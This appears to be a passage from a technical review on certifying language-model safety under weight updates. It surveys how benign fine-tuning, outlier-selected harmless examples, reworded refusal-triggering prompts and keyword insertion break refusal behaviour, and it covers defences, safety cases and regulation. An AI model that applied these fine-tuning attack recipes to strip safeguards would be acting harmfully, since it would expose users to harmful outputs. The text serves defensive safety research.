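In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether different sets of harmful requests identify the same weights. They applied existing methods to ten data sets, producing a list of components for each. They then measured overlap by dividing the number of components on all ten lists by the number on at least one. With Wei and colleagues' score, the overlap was 0.28 to 0.46 across four models, and it fell to 0.15 to 0.26 after they excluded generally useful weights. With a method that selects whole neurons, the overlap fell from a range of 0.48 to 0.62 to a range of 0.14 to 0.19.

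These figures look low partly because the measure is strict. If ten equally long lists share 80% of their entries and the remaining 20% of each is unique, the result is 0.8/(0.8 + 10 × 0.2) ≈ 0.29. A result of 0.15 could mean that the lists share as much as 64% of their entries. The lists are therefore not arbitrary, but a list from one data set can miss many weights that another would identify.

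*NeST* (2026) reports more stable results. It selects neurons with a classifier that separates harmful from harmless prompts, and the selections from different harmful data sets overlap by more than 90% in most models. But the neurons that detect a harmful request may not be the ones that cause a refusal. In Wei and colleagues' tests, more than half of Llama-2's attention heads could separate the two kinds of prompt with over 95% accuracy, but removing the most accurate of these heads isolated safety behaviour less effectively than removing weights by score.

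Results on freezing also conflict. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) describes SPPFT, which freezes a group of middle layers. Li and colleagues cite reports that freezing safety layers or neurons preserves safety, but they could not reproduce the procedure for picking the layers. Other methods restrict the directions of updates instead of individual weights. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) explains that SafeLoRA derives a safety subspace from the difference between a model's aligned and unaligned weights. SafeLoRA then projects a fine-tuning update onto that subspace if the update differs too much from its projection.

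### Budgets weighted by sensitivity

A better limit is smaller for sensitive weights and larger for the others. Suppose the neuron's total in the opening example may change by at most 1. A single limit on the distance the weights move must hold in the worst direction, so it is 1/√(50² + 1²) ≈ 0.02. Separate limits of 0.01 for the first weight and 0.5 for the second give the same guarantee, because 50 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.5 = 1. The second weight can now move 25 times as far, and the first can move half as far.

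For n weights, an equal split of the allowed output change gives

limit for weight i = allowed output change / (n × sᵢ)

where sᵢ is the largest size of the output's derivative with respect to weight i. For a proof, sᵢ has to cover every weight setting within the limits and every input in the specification. If the neuron can also receive the inputs 1 and 50, the limits above allow its total to change by 0.01 × 1 + 0.5 × 50 ≈ 25. Covering both inputs requires a limit of 0.01 for each weight, which is stricter than the single distance limit for the first input alone. Weighting therefore helps most when the same weights are sensitive on every input. Super weights seem to fit this description. In OLMo-1B, Subramanian and colleagues found nine weights that produced the largest spikes on all 1,000 texts they tried.

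Limits can also differ by layer. The earlier network has 32 layers of spectral norm 2, measured activations of length 1 and a margin of 1. With equal limits, each layer may change by about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. If each layer instead gets an equal share of the allowed output change, the last may change by about 0.02, but the first by only about 10⁻¹¹. Setting limits this way allows larger changes in the last layers, but the bound is still at least as loose for the early ones.

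The Fisher matrix can be used to estimate how much errors in each weight affect the model's average behaviour. Orr and colleagues found that its average diagonal entry was 6,000 times larger for one matrix than for another in the same layer's attention. For random rounding errors to contribute equally per weight to the KL divergence, errors in the more sensitive matrix would have to be about √6,000 ≈ 77 times smaller. Depth and broad layer type are therefore not enough to set a matrix's error budget.

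Activation size alone doesn't reliably predict a weight's sensitivity either. In a linear layer, the derivative with respect to a weight is proportional to its input, and the curvature is proportional to the square of that input. An input 50 times larger than average should mean 2,500 times the curvature, other things being equal. Subramanian and colleagues compared candidate super weights in Qwen2.5-0.5B with random weights from the same matrices. The curvature ratio averaged 2.5 and reached 74.5, but its median was 0.86, so a typical candidate had slightly less curvature than a random weight. The researchers nevertheless regard the results as support for the theory. Setting a budget would require measuring or bounding each weight's sensitivity instead of inferring it from an activation spike. The search for certified boxes described earlier does this indirectly, by widening the intervals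 of weights that hardly affect its bound.

### Whether the rankings last

A ranking of weights by sensitivity can change as soon as training starts. In the earlier two-weight network with output u·v, u is the more sensitive weight when u = 2 and v = 3. If training raises u to 4, v becomes more sensitive than u, and limits based on the old derivatives allow v to change too much.

Super weights appear to be more durable. Yu and colleagues found them at the same coordinates in Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B before and after instruction tuning, though their sensitivities may have changed. Subramanian and colleagues also report that super weights remain stable under low-rank adaptation, but their adapters changed only the attention matrices, so the super weights could not have moved.

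There is less reason to expect lists of safety-critical weights to last. They vary with the data used to find them, and the directions that affect safety can move during training, as the next section explains. A list of coordinates also becomes useless if someone reorders the neurons or rotates the vectors between layers. Anyone relying on estimated sensitivities would have to recompute the budget after each update.

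## How small benign fine-tuning updates weaken safety behaviour

A chat model that reliably refuses harmful requests can start to carry them out after further training on harmless, ordinary instructions, even if nobody intends harm. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic evidence of this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat separately on two collections of everyday instructions, Alpaca and Dolly, for one pass each. They also trained Llama-2 on LLaVA-Instruct, which pairs instructions with images.

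They then sent each model 330 requests that the companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share that scored 5, the most harmful rating.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
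| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each data set came with its own system prompt. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, but longer training did not always do so. Adding 250 refusal examples to Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's final rate to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 left it at 22.1%, still four times the original rate.

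Harmful data weakened safety behaviour far more than benign data did. Ten explicitly harmful examples raised Llama-2's rate of harmful responses from 0.3% to 50% in five training steps. At the learning rate used, 0.00005, no weight can have moved by much more than 0.00025 over those steps.

### Which harmless examples do the most damage

Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, searched ordinary data sets for the examples that most damage safety. They first scored each example by the squared length of its gradient, which is large when training on the example would change the model a lot. Over 90% of the top-scoring examples had extremely short answers, and models trained on very short answers gave short replies of little use to an attacker. The researchers therefore changed the score to favour longer answers.

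Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 highest-scoring Alpaca examples raised its average harmfulness from 1.18 to 3.47 on the 1-to-5 scale. Training on 100 explicitly harmful examples raised it to 3.55, while 100 random Alpaca examples left it nearly unchanged at 1.13. Including 20 of the selected examples in a set of 2,000 from Dolly still clearly increased harmfulness.

Random examples sometimes do more damage. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that 100 random Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 6.2% to 75.4%. In Wei and colleagues' experiments on freezing safety weights, described earlier, 100 Alpaca examples raised Llama-2's rate to 94%. Training settings probably explain much of the difference between studies' results, so a data set that is safe to train on in one setup may be unsafe in another.

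Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, rank examples by the direction of their updates instead of the size. They obtain a "danger direction" by training an adapter on unsafe replies and a "safety direction" by training one to prefer safe replies. For each example, they compute the update from a single gradient step and scale its part in each weight matrix to length 1. The example's score is the update's component along the danger direction minus its component along the safety direction.

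To test the scores, they trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each group of 1,000 examples, from the highest-ranked group to the lowest. The table compares the resulting attack success rates with those for Guan and colleagues' ranking.

| Group | Direction, Dolly | Direction, Alpaca | Gradient size, Dolly | Gradient size, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest) | 71.3% | 50.9% | 48.4% | 2.9% |
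| 2 | 29.5% | 19.1% | 34.7% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 10.2% | 18.7% | 7.3% | 7.1% |
| 4 | 7.3% | 7.3% | 36.4% | 7.1% |
| 5 (lowest) | 2.6% | 3.3% | 20.9% | 25.8% |

On Alpaca, the examples that Guan and colleagues' score ranks lowest did the most damage. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues skipped the scaling, so that their ranking also depended on the size of the update, the gap between their top and bottom Dolly groups shrank from 69 percentage points to 13. The direction in which an example moves the weights therefore predicts its damage much better than how far it moves them.

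### Harmless requests that the model refuses

Models sometimes refuse harmless requests because the wording sounds dangerous. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that training a model to answer such requests can also teach it to answer harmful ones. They reworded harmless Alpaca instructions until the model tended to refuse them, and kept the original harmless answers as training targets. A content filter flagged none of the resulting examples.

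After training on them, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an average harmfulness of 2.82 on AdvBench, compared with 1.13 after training on the original Alpaca examples and 4.64 after training on harmful ones. It refused ordinary instructions about as often as before, so the change was specific to harmful requests.

A simpler experiment inserted alarming keywords into harmless instructions, and its results depended on where the keywords went.

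| Keywords inserted | Refused before training | Attack success rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| One, at a random position | 33% | 11% |
| Four, at random positions | 91% | 69% |
| Four, at the end | 94% | 5% |

When the keywords always come at the end, the model can learn to ignore the end of the instruction and otherwise refuse as before. Scattering the keywords prevents this, so training weakens refusal more generally. Each result comes from a single run, but the gap between 69% and 5% is large.

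These data sets were built to cause harm, so training on them is not benign fine-tuning. But a developer with good intentions might create similar data by collecting harmless questions that a model wrongly refuses, in order to train it to answer them.

### Emergent misalignment

*Emergent misalignment* is a broader change in behaviour after training on a narrow set of flawed answers, as in the earlier insecure-code example. The training data need not contain any request that a model should refuse, though it is not strictly benign because the answers are bad.

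Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, trained two small models on 100 examples of bad medical advice or risky financial advice, using both full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters of rank 64. For the Llama model, the adapter has about 3% as many trainable weights as the model itself has weights. The table gives the average harmfulness of the models' responses to 520 AdvBench requests.

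| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, adapter | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, adapter | Llama-3.2-3B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Mathematics problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.94 | 3.78 | 4.71 | 3.82 |
| Explicitly harmful replies | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

An adapter trained on financial advice made the Llama model nearly as harmful as an adapter trained on explicitly harmful replies did. Restricting the number of trainable weights therefore gives no protection by itself. The adapters were trained for three passes over the data, while full fine-tuning used one, so the table doesn't show which method is riskier for the same amount of training.

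Fine-tuning on ordinary mathematics problems also greatly weakened the Qwen model's safety behaviour but had almost no effect on the Llama model's. Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but the Llama adapter trained on mathematics scored slightly lower on harmfulness than the original model.

### How far the weights move

Few of these experiments report the size of the update. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tracked its component along the danger direction while training adapters for Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples. As this component grew from 0 to about 6, the safety score assigned by a separate model fell only from about 5 to 4. The component then grew more slowly, while the score dropped below 1. With Alpaca, the final component ranged from about 8 after training on 3,000 examples to 12 after 50,000. The component along the safety direction stayed near zero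 throughout, so training did not simply reverse the safety update.

An update is at least as long as its component in any direction, so these weights moved at least 6 before safety collapsed. The harmful update that broke Qwen2.5-7B's safety in Chen and colleagues' maps was only 0.071 long, though the models and training methods differ.

The direction of an update can also be hard to interpret. Wang, Hu and colleagues compared updates to the attention value matrices of Llama-3.1-8B using cosine similarity, which is 1 for updates in the same direction and 0 for updates at right angles. The update from their reworded examples had a similarity of 0.62 with the update from the original Alpaca examples. Its similarity to an update from harmful training was only 0.14, compared with 0.11 for the original Alpaca examples. Comparing whole updates with the harmful one would therefore barely have distinguished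 the two data sets.

The difference was clearer, 0.13 against 0.04, in the 5% of weights where the reworded and original examples produced the most different updates. For a second harmful data set, the figures were 0.23 and 0.20. Identifying those weights requires first training on both versions of the data.

### Sharp directions and a bending path

Springer and colleagues argue that training on unrelated tasks damages safety because the path of fine-tuning, which at first misses the directions in weight space that matter for safety, later bends towards them. If only a few directions matter, an unrelated update should almost always miss them, as random noise does, unless its path bends in this way.

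The argument uses the gradient g and Hessian H of the fine-tuning loss at the starting weights, and the Fisher matrix F computed on safety prompts. The *sensitive subspace* consists of the d directions in which F is largest. The *Alignment Instability Condition* has three parts:

1. F is at least λ in every direction of the sensitive subspace, and its remaining eigenvalues add up to almost nothing. Safety then depends on a few sharply curved directions.
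2. The gradient g has almost no component in the sensitive subspace, so the first steps of training look safe.
3. The vector Hg, which describes how the path bends, does have a component there. Its length, weighted by the square root of F, is at least γ.

The derivation treats training as continuous movement down the gradient for a time t. For small t,

change in weights ≈ −t g + ½ t² H g

By the second condition, the first term barely enters the sensitive subspace. By the third, the second term enters it by a weighted length of at least ½γt². The quadratic estimate from an earlier section makes the KL divergence half the square of that length:

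KL divergence ≈ ½ × (½γt²)² = γ²t⁴/8

On this account, doubling the training time multiplies the damage to safety behaviour by 16. The model could then seem safe for a while and fail suddenly, even though the damage grows smoothly.

The paper defines safety as the average log-probability of ideal replies and assumes that the starting model already gives exactly those replies, which lets it equate damage with KL divergence. Real models don't meet this assumption, so their safety can rise or fall in direct proportion to t, which matters more than t⁴ early in training. An appendix weakens the assumption, but it directly assumes that the loss of safety is at least the quadratic estimate, up to a small error.

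That error can also be much larger than the predicted damage early in training, the only period to which the law applies. The error grows with the cube of the distance moved, and therefore with t³, while the predicted damage grows with t⁴. For small t, t³ is much larger than t⁴. At t = 0.1, for example, they are 0.001 and 0.0001.

The two-weight network shows that the three conditions can hold without any damage. As before, one token has logit u·v, with u = 2 and v = 3, and the other has a fixed logit of 6. If the fine-tuning loss is ½(v² − u²), its gradient, (−2, 3), is perpendicular to the only sensitive direction, (3, 2). The vector Hg is (2, 3), which gives γ = 6 and a predicted KL divergence of 4.5t⁴.

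Training moves the weights along the path u = 2eᵗ, v = 3e⁻ᵗ. Their product is always 6, so the output never changes. The path bends towards the direction that was sensitive at the start, but the sensitive direction turns as the weights move, and the path stays at right angles to it.

In another appendix, Springer and colleagues discuss how the sensitive subspace turns. Their result there requires γ to exceed a constant that depends on how fast the subspace turns, but they measured neither quantity for a language model. The bending they describe could well contribute to safety failures, but their proof does not establish the paper's conclusion that those failures are inevitable.

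### What the experiments test

Their experiments test the first condition and a related measure of risk. F had a few dominant eigenvalues in both models. They estimated F from the gradients of 100 safe replies. A matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so some of this concentration is automatic. The steep drop among the largest eigenvalues is better evidence that a few of them dominate.

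The *overlap score* applies F to the finished update after a random projection compresses both. It is the quadratic estimate of KL divergence, up to a factor of two. For full fine-tuning, the score was clearly higher for data sets of bad advice and explicitly harmful replies than for most of the harmless ones.

The overlap score for 100 Alpaca examples that an earlier method had selected as damaging was similar to that of harmless data, even though full fine-tuning on them raised the Llama model's harmfulness score to 3.70. The researchers suggest that the random projection added noise or that Alpaca is too varied.

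The score also showed no clear relation to harmfulness when models were fine-tuned with adapters. The proposed explanation is that adapters introduce new dominant directions, which makes the F of the original model a poor guide. This is a serious gap because many developers fine-tune with adapters.

The score can indicate a problem before anyone tests the model's behaviour, but calculating it requires the weights after training, and it does not measure how the path curved during training. The fourth-power law remains untested because computing γ required too much computation and the harmfulness results come only from the end of training.

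### Routing inside the model

Guo and colleagues propose that a model already represents harmful requests as harmful before safety training, and that the training mainly links this representation to a refusal. They propose that benign fine-tuning disrupts the link, which they call *routing*, but leaves the representation largely intact.

One study measured the sharpness of refusal behaviour for each weight matrix as the largest eigenvalue of a Fisher matrix, estimated from the gradients of the log-probability of a refusal. Extra safety training reduced sharpness about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then reduced it further in the middle layers, but raised it 11.2-fold in the last layer's down projection. In a comparison model trained to answer science questions, the same fine-tuning raised sharpness for that task only 1.2-fold.

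Guo and colleagues find that a few directions dominate and that these directions are much flatter after safety training. The Alignment Instability Condition also involves a few dominant directions, but it requires sharp curvature in the aligned model, so the two accounts do not fit together easily.

The rise in sharpness may also be an effect of the failure rather than its cause. The gradient of a reply's log-probability shrinks as the reply becomes more probable. With only two possible replies, the derivative of the log-probability of refusing with respect to the gap between the two logits is 1 − p, where p is the probability of refusing. A fall in p from 99% to 96.7% multiplies the square of this derivative by about 11. A slight drop in the probability of refusing will therefore increase this measure of sharpness, whatever caused the drop.

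A second test copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one. Copying the final-layer activations at the position of the first reply token restored 96.9% of the gap between refusing and complying. This result was nearly certain because only a normalization and the output matrix follow those activations, so it doesn't show that the last layer caused the failure. Copying activations from earlier layers had less effect, which suggests that later computation matters, although the later layers could also draw on information from other tokens, whose activations weren't replaced.

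Safety returns easily after fine-tuning, and this is the strongest support for routing, because a model that had lost the ability to recognize harmful requests would be unlikely to recover so quickly. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, ten safety examples brought the attack success rate down to 0%. After training on 5,000 Alpaca examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Starting each reply with a fixed refusal phrase, without changing any weights, lowered the attack success rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in one model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another.

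### Conflict with safety training

Another explanation is *gradient conflict*, in which some harmless examples push the weights in directions that undo safety training. The ranking by danger direction supports this explanation, at least for adapters. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 lowest-ranked Dolly examples left Qwen3-8B with an attack success rate of 2.6%.

Guo and colleagues tested whether removing the conflict preserves safety under full fine-tuning. For a Llama model with a small amount of extra safety training, 100 Alpaca examples chosen for low conflict gave an attack success rate of 54%, compared with 83% for random examples. Conflict makes the damage worse, but much of it remains even in the data with the least conflict. (They also tried Guan and colleagues' ranking, but that measures the size of an example's gradient and not whether it conflicts with safety.)

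In these tests, full fine-tuning on 100 examples weakened Llama-3.1's general knowledge as well as its safety, lowering its score on the MMLU test from 68.6% to 55.0%. With an adapter, the MMLU score fell only to 68.2%, and the attack success rate was 2.4%, compared with 75.4% for full fine-tuning. General disruption may therefore cause much of the damage under full fine-tuning, while the choice of examples matters more in training that changes the model less.

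In the reworded examples, the model's initial refusals are another cause of weakened safety, one that cannot be identified from the weights alone. In one test, Wang, Hu and colleagues wrote four versions of the same 100 instructions and kept the answers identical. As the share of instructions that the model initially refused rose from 6% to 88%, its harmfulness score after training rose from 1.07 to 2.03. This is consistent with both routing and gradient conflict. Training a model to answer what it used to refuse could weaken the link from recognition to refusal, and it could also push the weights against safety training.

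### When benign fine-tuning stays in the basin

Chen and colleagues conclude that benign fine-tuning stays inside a model's safety basin, which seems to contradict these results. However, they use "benign" more narrowly, to mean training on data that resembles the model's original training data. The developers' own update to Qwen fits that definition, but fine-tuning on Alpaca may not, even though Alpaca's content is harmless.

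The two sets of findings are therefore compatible. A data set can be harmless and still differ from the one that produced the model's safety behaviour. A company that trains a model on its own customer questions usually can't check how similar the two data sets are, because few developers publish their safety data.

### Limiting and steering updates

Several defences constrain the update during or after training. Lisa alternates between training on the user's data and on safety data, and penalizes large changes to the weights in either phase. Safe LoRA, described in the previous section, projects a finished adapter onto directions associated with safety training.

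*AsFT* defines the *alignment direction* as the difference between a model's aligned and unaligned weights. During training, it penalizes the squared length of the part of the update perpendicular to that direction. The table compares the methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat, trained with adapters on 1,000 examples of a news-classification task. Some runs replaced part of the data with harmful examples. The figures other than accuracy are the share of replies to malicious instructions that were unsafe.

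| Method | Clean data | 10% harmful | 20% harmful | Task accuracy at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2.4% | 17.6% | 46.8% | 84.3% |
| Lisa | 2.4% | 16.8% | 20.0% | 81.8% |
| Safe LoRA | 2.4% | 5.6% | 20.0% | 81.2% |
| AsFT | 1.6% | 4.0% | 6.0% | 84.3% |

AsFT gave the best combination of safety and accuracy when the data contained harmful examples. On clean data there was little damage to prevent, so the table is weak evidence about benign fine-tuning. Guan and colleagues tested Lisa on the harmless examples they had selected and found no balance between its two phases that easily prevented the damage. Mixing in as few as five safety examples reduced the damage.

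The paper attributes AsFT's success to the direction of the weight updates. In its tests, Llama-2 tolerated movement about 13 times as large along the alignment direction as along a harmful one, and the ratio was 44 for Qwen-2 and 67 for Gemma-2. These ratios show that harmful directions are more dangerous, but not that the alignment direction is special, because safety also survives large movements in random directions.

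AsFT may work mostly by limiting how far the weights move. In the paper's measurements, the cosine similarity with the alignment direction averaged 0.0006 for harmful updates and 0.0085 for random ones. If the alignment direction is a single vector, as this comparison treats it, the penalty applies to more than 99.99% of the squared length of both kinds of update, which makes it almost the same as a penalty on the whole distance moved.

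As a check, the researchers penalized movement along the alignment direction instead, and harmfulness stayed high. But penalizing one direction leaves nearly all of the update unconstrained, so harmfulness would also stay high if it depended on how far the weights moved. The paper doesn't include a better control, which would be a plain distance penalty that produced updates of the same length.

A variant of AsFT gives better evidence that direction matters. It uses harmful data to find a harmful direction and steers the update away from it. Averaged over five dataset sizes with 10% harmful examples, the variant lowered the harmful share from 14.8% to 9.0%, about half the reduction from standard AsFT, which lowered it to 3.2%. The variant may achieve less on benign data, where the damaging direction can be harder to identify.

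Springer and colleagues argue that projecting updates away from a fixed sensitive subspace offers only temporary protection, because the training path curves back into that subspace. This is true if the training program applies the projection only once, at the start. If it projects every update, the weights cannot move into the original subspace. Any damage must then come from other directions, including any that become sensitive during training, so the program would need to recompute the subspace as the weights change.

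Gentler methods also lose their effect as training continues. In Guo and colleagues' tests, attacks on Llama-3.1 trained with an adapter succeeded 2.4% of the time after 100 Alpaca examples but 44.8% after 5,000. Training that sought flat regions of the loss, using the adaptive sharpness described earlier, gave attack success rates of 63.3% and 68.5%. Passing a safety test after a short run is therefore weak evidence that a longer run on the same kind of data will be safe.

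## Using a limit on weight change in a safety argument

A developer who updates a model often has to show that it is still safe. A safety case does this by backing a safety claim with an argument and evidence, and all three can go out of date when the model changes. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), keeping a case current requires developers to continuously collect evidence, verify it and match it to model versions, but they lack the standards and automated tools to do this at scale.

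A limit on weight change could reduce this work. The developer would approve a region of weights once, and that approval would cover every later version inside the region.

### The argument and its premises

Call the approved region R. The argument has four premises:

1. The original model meets the specification.
2. Every permitted update leaves the weights inside R.
3. Every weight setting in R meets the specification.
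4. The specification covers the inputs the model receives in use.

If all four hold, every permitted version behaves as specified in use.

The original model has to be tested first because R has to contain its weights. As Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues point out, one possible update is to change nothing, so no update rule can guarantee safety if the original model already fails. The evidence that the original model meets the specification comes from a test on fresh examples. This test can mislead if the specification doesn't rule out a fault that the original model has, because every later version may then keep that fault and still be approved.

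Whoever controls the training can easily check that an update stays in R. The training program can enforce the limit at every step, and an auditor can compare the final weights with the region's boundaries. The auditor has to check the weights as stored, because rounding can move them outside R. For example, if a weight's interval runs from 1.9 to 2.1 and training leaves it at exactly 1.9, saving it in the 16-bit bfloat16 format changes it to about 1.898, just outside the interval. The limit also doesn't cover changes to anything other than the weights, such as the system prompt. Removing the system prompt made one Mistral model much less safe in the tests described earlier.

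The premise that all of R is safe needs a proof. The proof can be a certificate for the region or, if only the last layer changes, the simpler last-layer bound. Tests with random noise and Lipschitz constants estimated at a single point can't replace it. For a whole language model, the regions that current methods can certify are too small to permit useful training.

To cover the inputs, developers need a sample that represents real use and monitoring that detects when use changes. This coverage is most likely to fail when an update is needed, because developers often update a model after its inputs have changed or someone has found a new way to attack it. In both cases, the old sample leaves out the inputs that prompted the update.

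### Small steps that add up

If each update may move the weights by at most 0.001, then 1,000 updates in the same direction can move them by up to 1.0 in total. Updates in random directions would typically move them only about 0.03, but updates from similar training data tend to point the same way. If the region R extends 0.1 from the approved weights, the weights can leave it after 100 updates even though each update obeys the limit.

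A limit measured from the approved version prevents this. The developer keeps a copy of the approved weights, and the training program measures every new version against that copy, however many updates came before.

Behavioural tests can drift in the same way. If a test allows each release to be half a percentage point less accurate than the one before, accuracy can fall 10 points over 20 releases without any release failing. A fixed requirement, such as accuracy of at least 90%, stays the same for every release.

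If the weights reach the edge of R, the developer can certify a new region around the current weights, as long as every setting of the weights in that region meets the original specification. The weights may end up far from where they began, but this is acceptable because the guarantee depends on the specification, not the distance.

But each new certificate adds another chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample, so the allowance for sampling error has to grow with the number of certificates, as with the saved boxes described earlier.

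### Rare, severe failures

In their experiments, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a minimum average accuracy as the specification. A severe failure on one request in 10,000 would barely change that average, or the average loss used in sharpness measures.

A separate specification for dangerous requests helps, but a refusal rate of 99% still allows 10,000 harmful replies per million dangerous requests. A developer needs about 3 million sampled requests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a million of these requests gets a harmful reply. For the guarantee to cover all of R, the developer must prove that each sampled request gets a safe reply at every weight setting in R.

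Another option is to weight failures by severity. Suppose an ordinary mistake counts as 1 and a catastrophic one as 1,000. The allowance for sampling error grows with the range of the score, so with 10,000 examples and 99% confidence, these weights raise it from 0.015 to about 15. Such a certificate couldn't rule out an average harm equal to 15 ordinary mistakes per request. Getting the allowance back to 0.015 would take 10 billion examples.

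If a score has no upper limit, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues cap it so that their statistical guarantee applies. Every outcome beyond the cap then counts as equally bad. With a cap of 10, a failure that should count as 1,000 counts as 10, so the certified average may greatly understate the expected harm.

### Why refusal is hard to specify

A proof needs a rule that turns a model's outputs into a score. For a hate-speech filter, people can label a set of texts, and the score can measure how well the filter's answers match the labels. A proof that a model refuses harmful requests needs definitions of "harmful request" and "refusal", and neither is simple to write.

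The same question about a poison may come from a student or from someone planning a murder. A user can also spread a harmful request over several messages that each look innocent. A rule that searches for standard refusal phrases misjudges gibberish, as in the safety-basin maps. It also misjudges replies that begin with a refusal but then give the instructions.

A second language model could judge the replies instead. The specification would then be computable, but a proof would establish only that the judge classifies the replies as acceptable. If the judge fails to detect some kinds of harmful reply, the certified model may produce those replies throughout R. The proof would also have to account for how a weight change affects every token of the reply, and how those tokens affect the judge's output.

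Narrower specifications are easier to prove. For example, one might require that, for each of 10,000 listed prompts, the model gives a probability of at least 99% to a first token that starts a refusal. This condition is precise and involves only one set of logits per prompt, but it doesn't constrain the rest of the reply or the model's response to any other prompt.

### How regulators treat changing models

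Regulators already have to decide when a changed model needs a new review. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices that use AI submit a plan for future changes along with the device. Once the FDA has authorized both, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The agency's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that the plan describe the changes, include a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks.

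The protocol sets acceptance criteria before the manufacturer makes any change. It should include tests that compare the new version with both the original device and the last modified version, to guard against the gradual drift described above. The test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from different clinical sites. If a change fails its criteria and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the change doesn't go ahead.

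The FDA suggests "boundaries or guardrails that define the range of automatic updates". A certified weight region might serve as such a boundary. The guidance is not binding, but departing from an authorized plan can have legal consequences, including seizure of the device. The FDA's updated guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the same three-part plan.

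Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues describe FDA guidelines as allowing planned updates only if the manufacturer can show in advance that they are safe, and present their method as a way to do so. Under the FDA's 2024 guidance, the advance review covers the plan, and much of the evidence for each update comes from testing the modified device. A weight certificate for R could add to that evidence, but it guarantees only that the old specification still holds, so the manufacturer would still have to show that the update achieves its purpose.

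The European Union's AI Act raises the separate question of who is legally responsible for a modified general-purpose model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), as the law firm Freshfields explains them, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

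If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ operations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, most fine-tuning falls below the threshold, and companies above it have to document only their own changes and new training data. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026.

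Computation is a poor measure of how much an update affects safety. Suppose a developer trains a model on 2 trillion tokens and a customer fine-tunes all of it on 10 million. Each token takes about the same computation, so fine-tuning uses 1/200,000 of the original computation, or about 1/67,000 of the threshold. Yet Qi and colleagues seriously damaged Llama-2's safety behaviour in only five training steps. Conversely, a very long run at a tiny learning rate could cross the threshold while barely moving the weights. Staying below the threshold is therefore no evidence of safety, though the threshold is a reasonable way to spare small companies the full duties of a provider.

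It also doesn't apply to the original provider. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, any later training by that provider is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. The provider's duties continue throughout that lifecycle. They include keeping the documentation up to date and, for models with systemic risk, evaluating the model and reducing its risks.

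### What prompts developers to reassess a model

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) bases its thresholds on what models can do and how people use them, not on how far their weights have moved. One threshold concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Another applies if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that it can plausibly attribute largely to automated research. At each threshold, the policy recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that specified kinds of catastrophe will not become significantly more likely.

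A new model or the passage of time can also prompt an assessment. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities (Anthropic, 2026). An earlier version of the policy required evaluations every three months, which Anthropic later extended to every six. The current approach also provides for updates on individual models between regular risk reports.

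According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks, though their triggers may differ in detail.

Repeating safety tests when a model's capabilities change is a sensible way to find new dangers, but it can miss the loss of existing safeguards. For example, the ten steps of harmful training in Chen and colleagues' maps broke a model's safety behaviour but not its mathematics or coding, so a capability test would have missed the damage. A weight-distance trigger low enough to catch such a short update would also go off during ordinary fine-tuning. A simpler rule is to repeat the safety tests after every change to the weights, whatever its size.

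### When the weights are public

After releasing a model's weights, a developer can no longer keep updates inside R. All the weight settings in R may still be safe, but anyone with a copy of the model can train it until its weights leave R.

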